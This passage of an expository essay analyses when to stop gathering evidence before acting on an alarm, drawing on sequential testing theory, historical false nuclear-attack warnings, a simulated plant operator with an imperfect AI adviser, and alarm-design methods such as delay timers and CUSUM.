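A check is often a series of readings, and after each one the operator has to decide whether to wait for another. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) analyses this choice for an observer who has to decide between two hypotheses before an uncertain deadline. The observer incurs a small penalty for each unit of time, a larger one for a wrong answer, and another for missing the deadline.

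With no deadline, the best rule uses two fixed thresholds. The observer keeps collecting readings until the probability of one hypothesis rises to the upper threshold, and then accepts it, or falls to the lower threshold, and then accepts the other. Frazier and Yu proved that under a wide range of uncertain deadlines, the two thresholds should move towards each other over time. Each new reading is about as informative as the last, but the deadline is increasingly likely to arrive first. Eventually another reading isn't worth the risk of missing the deadline, and the observer should accept the more probable hypothesis.

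In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each reading pointed to the right answer 55% of the time. An observer who started with no opinion would need 11 more readings for one answer than for the other to be 90% sure, but only two more to be 60% sure. Waiting for the 11 can be worth it early on, but the observer may have to settle for two when the deadline is close. They also found that the observer should decide sooner, and so less accurately, when the deadline is less predictable or the penalty for missing it is larger.

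Frazier and Yu's model treats both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so the observer ends up choosing whichever hypothesis is more likely. At the plant, the thresholds would instead meet at the cost–loss ratio of 2%. With no time left, the operator should shut down unless the readings have brought the probability of a hazard below that ratio.

The result also depends on how the danger of waiting changes over time. If a vessel is likely to burst about 30 minutes after the alarm, waiting another minute becomes more dangerous as that time approaches. Under the exponential distribution used above, the danger is the same in every minute, so the evidence required stays constant.

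The plant also differs from Frazier and Yu's problem in that only a real hazard can destroy it, while their deadline arrives whichever hypothesis is true. Each minute without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the alarm was false. If the mean time to failure is 96 minutes and nothing has happened 96 minutes after the alarm, the probability of a hazard has fallen from 15.4% to 6.3%.

### False alerts of nuclear attack

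In missile warning, the time available is short and the response itself is catastrophic. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack had inexplicably got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that six minutes after the warning, satellite data had failed to confirm the attack.

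Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 missiles and then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning President Carter when the aide called a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 9, but other accounts date them to June 3, 1980, the night of another false alert.

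That night, a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD reported within minutes that no sensor had detected a launch, but the alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display, longer than a land-based Soviet missile would have taken to arrive. Three days later the fault recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

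The operators could recognise these alarms as false because the satellites and radars were separate from the computers that had failed. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers would need access to the original readings to make the same check. Starting the engines was also a sensible first response, since it protected the bombers from a surprise attack and the crews could switch the engines off again.

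Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov's check had the great advantage of taking almost no time, but it relied on an assumption about American plans. The system's newness was another reason for doubt, because false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life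 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

### How long a president has

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, calculated how long an American president would have to decide how to respond to a missile warning. A satellite first detects the heat of a launch, and radar then has to confirm it, which takes between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes from launch. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and the president's order takes at least three minutes to carry out, so a president who waits for the radar has about 17.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives in about 12 minutes, which leaves the president at most 2.5 minutes and possibly no time at all.

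Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and six of them led to a more serious "threat assessment conference". None of the threats was real. Marsh used the six to compare two policies. Under "launch on warning", the president could retaliate after a single type of sensor had reported an attack. With about one serious false alarm a year, a president who trusted such reports could start a war by mistake within about a year. Under "launch under attack", the president could retaliate only after both satellites and radar had reported an attack. Starting a war by mistake would then require two unrelated false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, which Marsh estimated would happen less than once in 19,000 years.

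The second figure is probably much too reassuring, because it assumes that the two sensors fail independently. A single event can mislead both, as when a harmless rocket produces heat and a radar echo. In 1995 Russian warning crews took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached the country's leaders, who chose not to respond.

A crisis can also remove the need for a second sensor. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a later model, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that signs of attack from any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence suggested that an attack was likely, one false alarm from satellites or radar could therefore be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during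 a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

### False alarms that outlast the decision time

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated the risk that officers would fail to recognise a false alarm before they had to decide. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, about half of all lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They thought both sides might feel forced to adopt it, because a stricter policy would leave almost no time to respond.

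Barrett and colleagues adapted this approach. They assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution with mean y, so the chance that it is still unresolved after a decision time of w is:

e^(−w/y)

Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Under launch on warning, their most likely decision times are 20.25 minutes for a land-based missile and 3.25 minutes for one from a submarine. They took these values largely from Wallace and colleagues. With these values, about 0.3% of false alarms that looked like a land-based attack would outlast the decision time, compared with 40% of those that looked like an attack from a submarine.

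An evaluation is much more likely to outlast the decision time when the apparent attack comes from submarines rather than from land. At the 1983 rate of 255 evaluations a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21. By a rough calculation, the chance that at least one of them would outlast the decision time is about 6% if all looked like land-based attacks, and about 50% if just one in 13 looked like a submarine attack.

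Marsh had already criticised Sennott and Crissey's earlier version of the model. That version counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, although officers resolved nearly all of them by routine procedures. Marsh attributed the rising number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the rules for calling them. The earlier version also assumed that a country would retaliate automatically if it couldn't resolve an alarm in time, whereas a president could decide to wait.

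In Banner's interview *Untrustworthy PALS* (1986), Wallace said that people with only a minute to decide fall back on standard procedures and do no better than a computer. This is a good argument against relying on human judgement when there is no time to use it. But the better default when time runs out depends on which mistake is worse, so even if a machine might shut down a plant on its own, it doesn't follow that one should launch missiles.

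A plant that shuts down needlessly loses some production, so an operator with no time left to check an alarm should shut it down. Retaliating against a nuclear attack that never happened starts a nuclear war. If the attack is real, retaliating quickly may save some missiles from destruction, but it can't save the cities that the incoming warheads are about to hit. If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as a failure to launch in time, launching is the better choice only when the probability of an attack is above 99%. The probability is far lower when an alarm is still unresolved, so a president who has run out of time should not launch.

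Supporters of rapid launch reply that the ability to retaliate before the missiles land deters an enemy from attacking. This benefit is real, and considering only the harm from a single mistaken launch leaves it out. But the benefit is smaller if enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate later.

### What more time would be worth

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, allow for leaders who decide to wait. Their median estimate of the chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm is 0.9% a year, and their mean estimate is 2%. If leaders would believe such an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range in the main case runs from 0.02% to 7% a year. Much of the uncertainty comes from guessing how leaders would respond to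 an alarm that almost none of them has faced.

The absence of a mistaken launch so far doesn't show that the risk is low. If the risk were 2% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 40 years without one. The Hudson Institute makes a similar point about the close calls, which could mean either that the safeguards work or that both countries have been lucky.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated the effect of keeping each country's missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. If both countries did this and each believed the other was doing it, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but officers would have time to resolve more of them. If both countries instead lowered their alert level half the time, the median risk would fall only to 0.5%.

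Wallace recommended a similar agreement on submarines in 1986, along with command centres that could survive an attack. Leaders who knew they could still respond after the first warheads landed would lose much less by waiting to see whether an alarm was true. Marsh noted that waiting can be enough to identify a false alarm. If the warning system predicts an impact in ten minutes and nothing has landed after 15, there was probably no launch.

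## A simulated plant operator with an imperfect AI adviser

The formulas for stopping and checking treat each alarm as a single decision. But in a control room alarms keep coming, and the operator also has to watch instruments when no alarm is sounding. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulated an operator in this position whose AI adviser gives false alarms and misses hazards. They wanted to know whether the best way to treat the adviser depends on the plant and on the adviser's errors. The simulated operator follows fixed rules, and no people took part.

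### A plant reduced to one number

The state of the plant is a single number, X, which could stand for a pressure or a temperature. It starts at 50, and anything above 100 is a disaster. At each step X changes by this rule:

X(i) = max{0, aX(i−1) + bz}

Here z is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and b sets the size of the random jumps. The constant a is 0.99, so X tends to fall by 1% a step. X can't go below zero, and a run lasts 1,000 steps.

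The AI has the true values of X for the next two steps and should sound the alarm if either is above 100. To make the AI imperfect, the simulation draws a whole number from 1 to 1,000 at each step. With the false-alarm setting at 300, any draw up to 300 sets off the alarm, whatever the next values of X are. With the miss setting at 800, any draw above 800 keeps the alarm silent even if a disaster is coming. The alarm never sounds on two steps in a row.

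The operator sees X only through a noisy reading. The typical error is about k units, where k is 1 for good instruments and 5 for poor ones. When the alarm sounds, the operator compares the reading with two personal limits:

- At or below the lower limit, the operator dismisses the alarm and carries on.
- Between the limits, the operator checks, which means letting the plant run for one more step and taking a second reading.
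- Above the upper limit, the operator stops the plant, and X goes to 0 and then back to 50.

After a check, the operator carries on only if the second reading is at or below the lower limit. In one example, the limits are 60 and 75. The first reading is 63.6, so the operator checks. The second is 74.0, so the operator stops the plant. A first reading of 74.0 would have led only to a check, but a check takes up one of the two steps of warning, so there is no time for a second one.

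Venger and Dozortsev treat the limits as the operator's personality traits. An operator with a low upper limit has a lot of "apprehension" and accepts only a small chance of disaster. One with a low lower limit has a lot of "doubt" and needs more certainty before dismissing an alarm.

The last parameter, h, is the operator's trust that the AI misses nothing. When the alarm is silent, each limit rises towards 100:

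limit without an alarm = limit + h × (100 − limit)

At h = 0, the operator behaves the same way whether or not the alarm sounds. At h = 1, both limits rise to 100 when the alarm is silent, so the operator never acts without an alarm. At h = 0.4, limits of 60 and 70 rise to 76 and 82 when the alarm is silent, so the operator responds to a reading of 73 with a shutdown if the alarm is sounding and does nothing if it is silent. In the terms used earlier, h measures reliance and the two limits determine compliance.

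### How larger jumps shorten the warning

A larger b makes danger arrive faster. Suppose X is 75. Two steps later it will be about 73.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.41b, which is 9.9 when b = 7 and 14.1 when b = 10. The disaster level of 100 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above the average when b = 7 and 1.9 when b = 10. Making the jumps 43% larger raises the chance of X being above 100 at that point about eightfold, from about 0.4% to 3%.

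At b = 10, the chance falls to 0.4% only when X is down to about 63. An operator who wanted to take the same risk in both plants would therefore dismiss alarms at readings up to 75 in the slower plant, but only up to about 63 in the faster one.

### The calm scenario

In the first scenario b was 7, the instruments were good (k = 1), the AI missed nothing and the operator trusted its silence completely (h = 1). A real threat arose 1.41 times per run on average. The operator lost 200 points for each shutdown and 1 for each check, and gained 100 for each false alarm dismissed. The operator also gained 300 for stopping the plant when a disaster was coming and the AI had stayed silent. Venger and Dozortsev simulated each pair of limits 200 times and looked for the pair with the highest average score among those that led to no more than 0.05 accidents per 1,000 steps.

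The best lower limit was 75. With that limit fixed, Venger and Dozortsev report these results:

| Upper limit | Accidents per 1,000 steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.015 | 19,903 |
| 80 | 0.030 | 20,036 |
| 85 | 0.050 | 20,242 |
| 90 | 0.045 | 20,159 |
| 95 | 0.050 | 20,132 |

The best pair of limits was 75 and 85. An operator using these limits dismisses most alarms, checks when the reading is fairly high and stops at once only when it is very high. With a lower limit of 70, the best score was 19,759. With both limits at 80, the accident rate rose to 0.080, above the cap.

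Because the AI missed no hazards, every accident followed an alarm that the operator had dismissed or was still checking. As the upper limit rose from 75 to 85, the operator checked in cases where a more cautious one would have stopped, and accidents became more common. This fits the rule that checking is dangerous when a hazard can become an accident before the check ends.

The accident rates are based on very few events, however. In 200 runs, rates of 0.045 and 0.050 mean nine and ten accidents. Even the difference between three accidents with an upper limit of 75 and ten with a limit of 85 could be due to chance. The rejected pair of 80 and 80 led to 16 accidents, which isn't clearly different from ten either. A strategy with ten accidents in 200 runs could have a true rate from about 0.02 to 0.09, so it's impossible to tell whether the winning pair met the cap.

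Venger and Dozortsev also tried stricter strategies over 400 runs. Limits of 70 and 70 led to two accidents, a rate of 0.005, and limits of 65 and 90 led to none. Both were clearly safer than the winning strategy, but the difference between two accidents and none is too small to rank them.

### The dangerous scenario

The second scenario had larger jumps (b = 10), poorer readings (k = 5) and an AI with its miss setting at 800. Real threats arose 2.64 times per run. With full trust in the AI's silence, no pair of limits kept accidents within the cap. Even with both limits at 55, the lowest level tested, there were 0.11 accidents per 1,000 steps, more than twice the cap.

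A short calculation explains why. The AI can normally detect a coming disaster on two successive steps, with a 20% chance of giving no alarm on each, so it misses both times in 4% of cases. With 2.64 threats per run, that predicts 2.64 × 0.04, or 0.106, accidents, almost exactly what the simulation produced. The match is probably partly luck, since the number of threats depends on how often the operator stops the plant, but it shows that the accidents came from disasters the AI missed on both steps. An operator with h = 1 ignores the instruments until an alarm sounds, so lowering the limits cannot prevent a disaster that comes without one.

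Venger and Dozortsev then lowered h to 0.40, which let the operator act on a high reading without an alarm. They tried two prices for a check, 1 point and 50 points, and their results for the pairs of limits that met the cap were:

| Lower and upper limits | Accidents per 1,000 steps | Score when a check costs 1 | Score when a check costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 55 | 0.000 | 11,293 | 11,293 |
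| 55 and 60 | 0.010 | 13,333 | 12,627 |
| 55 and 65 | 0.010 | 14,285 | 13,152 |
| 55 and 70 | 0.015 | 14,628 | 13,151 |
| 60 and 60 | 0.015 | 13,914 | 13,914 |
| 60 and 65 | 0.020 | 15,391 | 14,867 |
| 60 and 70 | 0.030 | 15,955 | 15,017 |
| 65 and 65 | 0.020 | 15,678 | 15,678 |

When the penalty for checking was small, limits of 60 and 70 scored highest. When it was large, the best limits were both 65, which left no checking zone. The operator carried on at 65 or below and stopped above 65.

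At limits of 60 and 70, the score was 938 points lower in the column where each check deducted 49 more points, so the operator checked about 19 times per run. Checking therefore stops being worthwhile when each check deducts more than about 15 points, which is less than a tenth of the deduction for a shutdown. That figure is very rough because the two strategies' scores were so close to begin with.

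Venger and Dozortsev state that when checks carry a small penalty, limits of 60 and 70 beat every other permitted pair at p < 0.001. Their averages and standard deviations don't support this for the comparison with the runner-up, 65 and 65. The difference is 277 points, with a standard error of about 177, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The claim could still be right if both strategies faced the same sequences of random numbers and the test compared them run by run. The result is firmer when checks carry a large penalty, where 65 and 65 won by 661 points and the ordinary test gives p < 0.001.

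Another of the paper's conclusions doesn't match the table. The paper says that if the cap on accidents fell to about 0.01, the best strategy would have low values of both limits, meaning 55 or 60. But limits of 55 and 65 also had an accident rate of 0.010, and they scored higher than 55 and 60 at either price. Only a cap below 0.010 would make 55 and 55 the best choice, and the difference between its accident rate and 0.010 is two accidents in 200 runs.

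One combination that exceeded the cap is hard to explain. Limits of 65 and 70 led to an accident rate of 0.105, five times the rate at 65 and 65, although the only difference was that the operator checked readings between 65 and 70 instead of stopping at once. Checking uses up time, which tends to raise the accident rate, but limits of 60 and 70 have a wider checking zone and led to a rate of only 0.030.

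### What the score rewards

In both scenarios, most of the score comes from dismissing false alarms. The AI gives a random alarm on 30% of steps, except that it never does so twice in a row, so each run has about 230 alarms, almost all of them false. In the calm scenario, which has 1.41 real threats per run, only about one alarm in 160 is true, compared with about one in six or seven at the plant in the running example. Dismissing every false alarm would earn about 23,000 points, close to the winning strategy's 20,242.

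As a result, a better AI would have produced a worse score. A perfect adviser would give the operator no false alarms to dismiss. The operator would stop the plant 1.41 times per run, lose 200 points each time and finish with about −280 points. Researchers can still use the score to compare two operators who face the same AI, but not to judge which AI is better for the plant.

The reward also makes operators who rarely shut down look better. An operator who shuts down for a false alarm loses 200 and misses out on the 100 for dismissing it, ending up 300 worse off than one who dismisses it. At a real plant, dismissing a false alarm avoids the cost of a shutdown but earns nothing extra.

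An accident, however, does not reduce the score. Only the cap on the accident rate keeps the operator from ignoring every alarm, and strategies below the cap get no credit for being safer. Venger and Dozortsev acknowledge that a 5% chance of catastrophe would normally be unacceptable. They defend it because trainees on a simulator face emergencies repeatedly, but the cap determines which strategy wins.

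Suppose the penalty for an accident were 10,000 points, equal to 50 shutdowns, the same ratio as at the plant in the running example. In the calm scenario, limits of 75 and 85 would then score 19,742 and limits of 75 and 75 would score 19,753, which is effectively a tie. With a larger penalty, the operator with limits of 75 and 75, who never checked and stopped at any reading above 75, would score higher. Venger and Dozortsev's example of the damage they have in mind is a nuclear disaster, which is surely worse than 50 shutdowns. In the dangerous scenario with a small penalty for checks, 65 and 65 would score higher than 60 and 70 once the penalty for an accident exceeded that for about 139 shutdowns. All these break-even points are uncertain because the accident counts are uncertain.

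### Which effects the simulation can separate

According to the abstract, the best strategy depends on the speed of the hazard and on the AI's rates of Type I and Type II errors. The simulation can't support the claim about Type I errors, because the false-alarm setting stayed at 300 throughout. Venger and Dozortsev chose such a high value because trainees need practice at recognising false alarms. That is reasonable for a training tool, but it means they never measured the effect of making false alarms rarer.

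Under their rules, cutting false alarms might even increase accidents. An operator who fully trusts the AI's silence looks at the instruments only when an alarm sounds, so each false alarm is a random reminder to look. A cautious operator who looks and finds a reading of 80 will stop the plant, perhaps just before a disaster that the AI would have missed. False alarms in real life can also prompt useful checks, but they tire and annoy people, and the simulated operator never gets tired.

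The effect of misses is no clearer. Between the two scenarios, the jumps got larger, the readings got worse, the AI began to miss hazards and the operator's trust fell. The best limits moved from 75 and 85 to 60 and 70, and any of the four changes could have contributed. By the calculation above, larger jumps alone would bring the lower limit from 75 to about 63 at equal risk, so they could account for most of its fall. Running the dangerous scenario again with b = 7 would have tested this directly.

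Two comparisons do change one thing at a time. The first varied the cost of a check in the dangerous scenario, and raising it made the checking zone not worth having, as the theory predicts. The second is more informative. With both limits at 55, lowering h from 1 to 0.40 reduced the number of accidents in 200 runs from 22 to none, which is far too large a difference to be chance. When an AI misses hazards, an operator who watches the instruments when the AI gives no alarm can prevent accidents that no amount of caution about its alarms would prevent.

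This advantage may be smaller at a real plant, where the alarm and the instruments can share the same faults. The simulation draws the AI's errors at random, independently of how close X is to 100 and of the errors in the operator's reading.

The simulation demonstrates that one fixed attitude to an AI adviser won't suit every plant, but it can't be used to set the limits for a real one. Venger and Dozortsev planned to test people next. They would record the readings at which each person dismissed, checked or obeyed the AI's advice, and work out that person's limits from those choices. They do not appear to have published that experiment. Until someone does it, there is no evidence that real operators have stable limits of this kind, or that anxiety determines them.

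### People at a simulated chemical plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering rather than working operators, and the average age was 25. One group had an ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. A second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, and a third had this filtering and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both, plus an AI that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps suited to the situation.

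Each participant faced three faults. In the first two, the pressure in a methanol tank began to fall, and the participant had to restore it by adjusting the nitrogen supply or switching to a backup. The third was a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant couldn't repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor under control for 18 minutes, by which time a field worker would have fixed it.

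The AI helped with the two simpler faults. Participants who had it reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster than those with the same screens but no AI, and fewer alarms went off because they dealt with the fault before it spread. In the second fault, the consequences for the plant were also less severe. In the alarm flood, where people most needed help, the AI made no detectable difference to errors or consequences, and the only significant change was that participants acknowledged more alarms. These two groups had 21 people each after exclusions, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

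Filtering out non-critical alarms seemed to help more in the alarm flood. Participants with the filter made fewer errors than those without it (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor temperature from spiking for longer, although their cooling settings were further from the recommended value. In the simpler faults, which set off few alarms to filter, the filter made no difference to errors. This bears on the question Venger and Dozortsev left open, since it suggests that the number of unneeded alarms matters most in an emergency. However, a non-critical alarm is not quite the same as a false one. Amazu and colleagues also made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so they could expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 by chance.

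*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, compared people with and without AI support at the same simulated plant. The study of 47 participants found that the AI improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is inconsistent about whether the AI helped people understand what was happening in the plant. The abstract reports greater situational awareness, but the introduction warns that the AI may reduce it and lead people to rely on the system too much. If the warning is right, an operator with a good AI might move towards h = 1, the setting that caused so many accidents in the simulation.

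Neither experiment varied how often the AI was wrong, so neither shows how people would treat an adviser with a known rate of false alarms or misses. An older study that Abbas and colleagues describe has the same limitation. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a support system for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant, and the system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

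Abbas and colleagues also used records of the plant and of each participant's actions to predict, while a fault was still in progress, whether that person would handle it successfully. The predictions were right 95.8% of the time. The team proposes that the software could step in when it predicts that the operator will fail. Venger and Dozortsev similarly propose adjusting how much an AI explains according to how anxious the operator is. A practical advantage of basing predictions on what people do at the controls is that nobody has to measure their personality first.

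A simulated operator can be checked against real ones. Abbas and colleagues describe another study, in which Balaji and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of an operator from eye-tracking data and gave it the same plant disturbance as 11 people. The model found the cause, took the necessary action and generally performed much as they did. The sample was small, but Venger and Dozortsev's simulated operator has not yet been tested against people even on that scale.

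## Why a surer alarm comes later

In Venger and Dozortsev's simulation, the AI had data for the next two steps no matter how many errors it made. Most real alarms become more accurate only by collecting more evidence, and the hazard keeps developing in the meantime.

Process engineers therefore judge an alarm by its average detection delay, which an ROC curve leaves out, as well as by its false-alarm and miss rates. *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) shows how to calculate all three for an alarm on a single measurement and how to trade them off.

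### Waiting for several high readings

The simplest way to wait for more evidence is to use a delay timer, which sounds the alarm only after n readings in a row have exceeded the threshold. A single spike from a noisy sensor then doesn't trigger the alarm.

Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, treat the timer as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each high reading moves it one state closer to the alarm, and a low reading sends it back to the start. Suppose that readings are independent, and that each one exceeds the threshold with probability p when the plant is safe and q when it is in danger. If the alarm stops at the first low reading, then:

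false-alarm rate = pⁿ

miss rate = 1 − qⁿ

mean wait = (1 − qⁿ) / [(1 − q)qⁿ] readings

The two rates are shares of readings here, not of shifts. The mean wait includes the reading that sets off the alarm and assumes that the last reading before the hazard was low. (Adnan and colleagues count from zero, which makes their delays about one reading shorter.)

If readings exceed the threshold 5% of the time in safety and 90% of the time in danger, the timer performs as follows:

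| High readings required | False-alarm rate | Mean gap between false alarms | Mean wait in danger | No alarm within 3 readings | No alarm within 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 readings | 1.1 readings | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 2 | 0.25% | 420 readings | 2.3 readings | 10.9% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 8,420 readings | 3.7 readings | 27.1% | 0.5% |

With one reading a minute, requiring three high readings in a row instead of one reduces false alarms from one every 20 minutes to one about every six days. It also delays the alarm by less than three minutes on average. That delay is well worth accepting if the plant takes ten minutes to fail. But if the plant fails after three readings, the stricter rule raises the chance of no alarm in time from 0.1% to 27.1%.

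The best setting therefore depends on the speed of the hazard. Suppose the plant in the running example uses this timer, with a reading every minute, eight-hour shifts and an operator who shuts down immediately at every alarm. Over 10,000 shifts, the approximate total costs are:

| High readings required | Failure after 3 minutes | Failure after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,400 | 6,850 |
| 3 | 1,980 | 670 |
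| 4 | 5,030 | 330 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 660 |

Requiring four high readings is best for the slower hazard but useless for the faster one, because that failure happens before the fourth reading. Any time the operator spends checking adds to these delays.

Adnan and colleagues study a similar design in which the alarm also needs n low readings in a row to switch off. Raising n from one to five cuts both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate from 25.3% to 1.0%, but lengthens the average delay from 0.2 to 7.7 readings. They set limits of 4% for false alarms, 3% for misses and six readings for delay. Only n = 4 meets all three, with a delay of 5.0 readings.

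But the paper's figures seem to mix two versions of the fault. The delays fit faulty readings with a variance of 2, as the paper states, while the miss rates fit a standard deviation of 2. With that wider scatter, the four-reading timer would take about seven readings and exceed the limit. The trade-off is real, but the numbers aren't safe to reuse in a design.

A less strict timer can reduce the trade-off. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, studies timers that require only some of the last n readings to be high. In the example above, requiring two of the last three would reduce the share of fast hazards missed from 27.1% to 2.8%. The false-alarm rate would be about 0.7%, much higher than with three in a row but still far below the 5% for a single reading.

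These calculations assume independent readings. If a sensor drifts upwards, one false high reading makes the next more likely, and waiting for three removes far fewer false alarms than calculated. Taking readings more often doesn't solve this, since readings a second apart tend to share the same error. The formulas also need up-to-date values of p and q. Asaadi, Aslanseefat and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Design of Alarm Systems in Industrial Processes*, compare the latest 200 readings with past safe data and adjust the threshold when the two have diverged.

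### Adding up the evidence

A delay timer discards evidence when it restarts. If a low reading follows two high ones, the timer restarts, even though two high readings out of three would be very unusual in a safe plant.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total. For each reading, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is in danger than in safety. The total can't fall below zero, so a long safe period doesn't leave a large negative total that a new hazard would have to offset. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level.

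In the example, a high reading adds ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, to the CUSUM total, and a low one subtracts ln(0.95/0.10), or 2.25. The alarm level is 8.6, so three high readings in a row set off the alarm, as they do with the timer. The sequence high, high, low, high, high also sets off the CUSUM alarm, because it brings the total to 9.3, while the timer would need another high reading. If failure comes after five readings, the timer gives no alarm in time for 12.5% of hazards and CUSUM for 6.0%. False alarms are only about 5% more frequent with CUSUM than with the timer.

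How much better could any method do? Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a tribute to the statistician Gary Lorden, describe how his early work on this problem grew out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1971 Lorden considered every rule whose false alarms are at least γ readings apart on average, and judged each by its average delay in the worst case. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible delay approaches:

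ln γ / D

Here D is the average amount that one reading taken during danger adds to the CUSUM total. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Page's test comes as close to this limit as any rule can. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's standard.

In the example, D is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25, or 2.38. With false alarms 8,420 readings apart, the formula gives a delay of 3.8 readings. The three-reading timer's delay is slightly shorter, at 3.7 readings, which is possible because the formula is exact only in the limit.

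The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about one reading to it. The increase is small because each reading is so informative. If readings exceeded the threshold only 10% of the time in danger and 5% of the time in safety, the same improvement would add about 110 readings. A designer with weak evidence may have to choose between frequent false alarms and an alarm that comes too late.

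*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies Lorden's formula to software that checks a language model's output for invented claims, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the software is allowed one false alarm every 100 tokens on average, the shortest possible delay under the formula is about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11–13 tokens to flag the invented claims they caught, which is about the length of the average invented passage. They caught fewer than a third, and including the claims they missed raised the average delay to 56–66 tokens.

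Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the data. Researchers usually grade such monitors by the area under the ROC curve over all tokens, which doesn't measure how soon the alarm comes after an invention starts.

### When a late alarm counts as a miss

Average delay can also be the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose one alarm always takes four readings to sound, while another takes one reading for 80% of hazards and 21 for the rest. The first has the shorter average delay, four readings against five. But if failure comes after three readings, the first alarm misses every hazard and the second misses only 20%.

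Statisticians have therefore studied a version of the problem in which an alarm after the deadline counts as a miss. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) recommends this measure for safety-critical systems. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, credit the idea to Bojdecki and develop it for a deadline of any length. They aim to maximise the chance that the alarm sounds within a set number of readings after the hazard starts, while keeping the average gap between false alarms at or above a given minimum.

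If the alarm must come at the first dangerous reading, the best rule is the Shewhart test, which judges each reading alone. Earlier readings all come from the safe period, so they can't help. With a longer deadline, the best rule combines the evidence from the most recent readings, over a window as long as the deadline. Its threshold also changes with those readings, because strong recent evidence may be worth keeping for the next decision.

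Tajer and Heydari prove that a simpler rule with a fixed threshold is close to optimal once the deadline is longer than ln γ / D, the quantity in Lorden's result. For the three-reading timer in the example, this is 3.8 readings. A hazard that leaves only three readings therefore ends before evidence arriving at the average rate would justify such a rare alarm. The designer has to accept more false alarms, find a more informative sensor or slow the hazard down.

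An alarm can also gain time by predicting that a measurement will reach a dangerous level. The NASA paper *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes* (Martin, 2010) presents an alarm that sounds when the probability of crossing a critical level within a set number of future steps is high enough. For a given chance of catching a crossing, this alarm gives the fewest possible false alarms. Predicting further ahead leaves more time to act, but the prediction is usually less certain.

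### Alerting now or later

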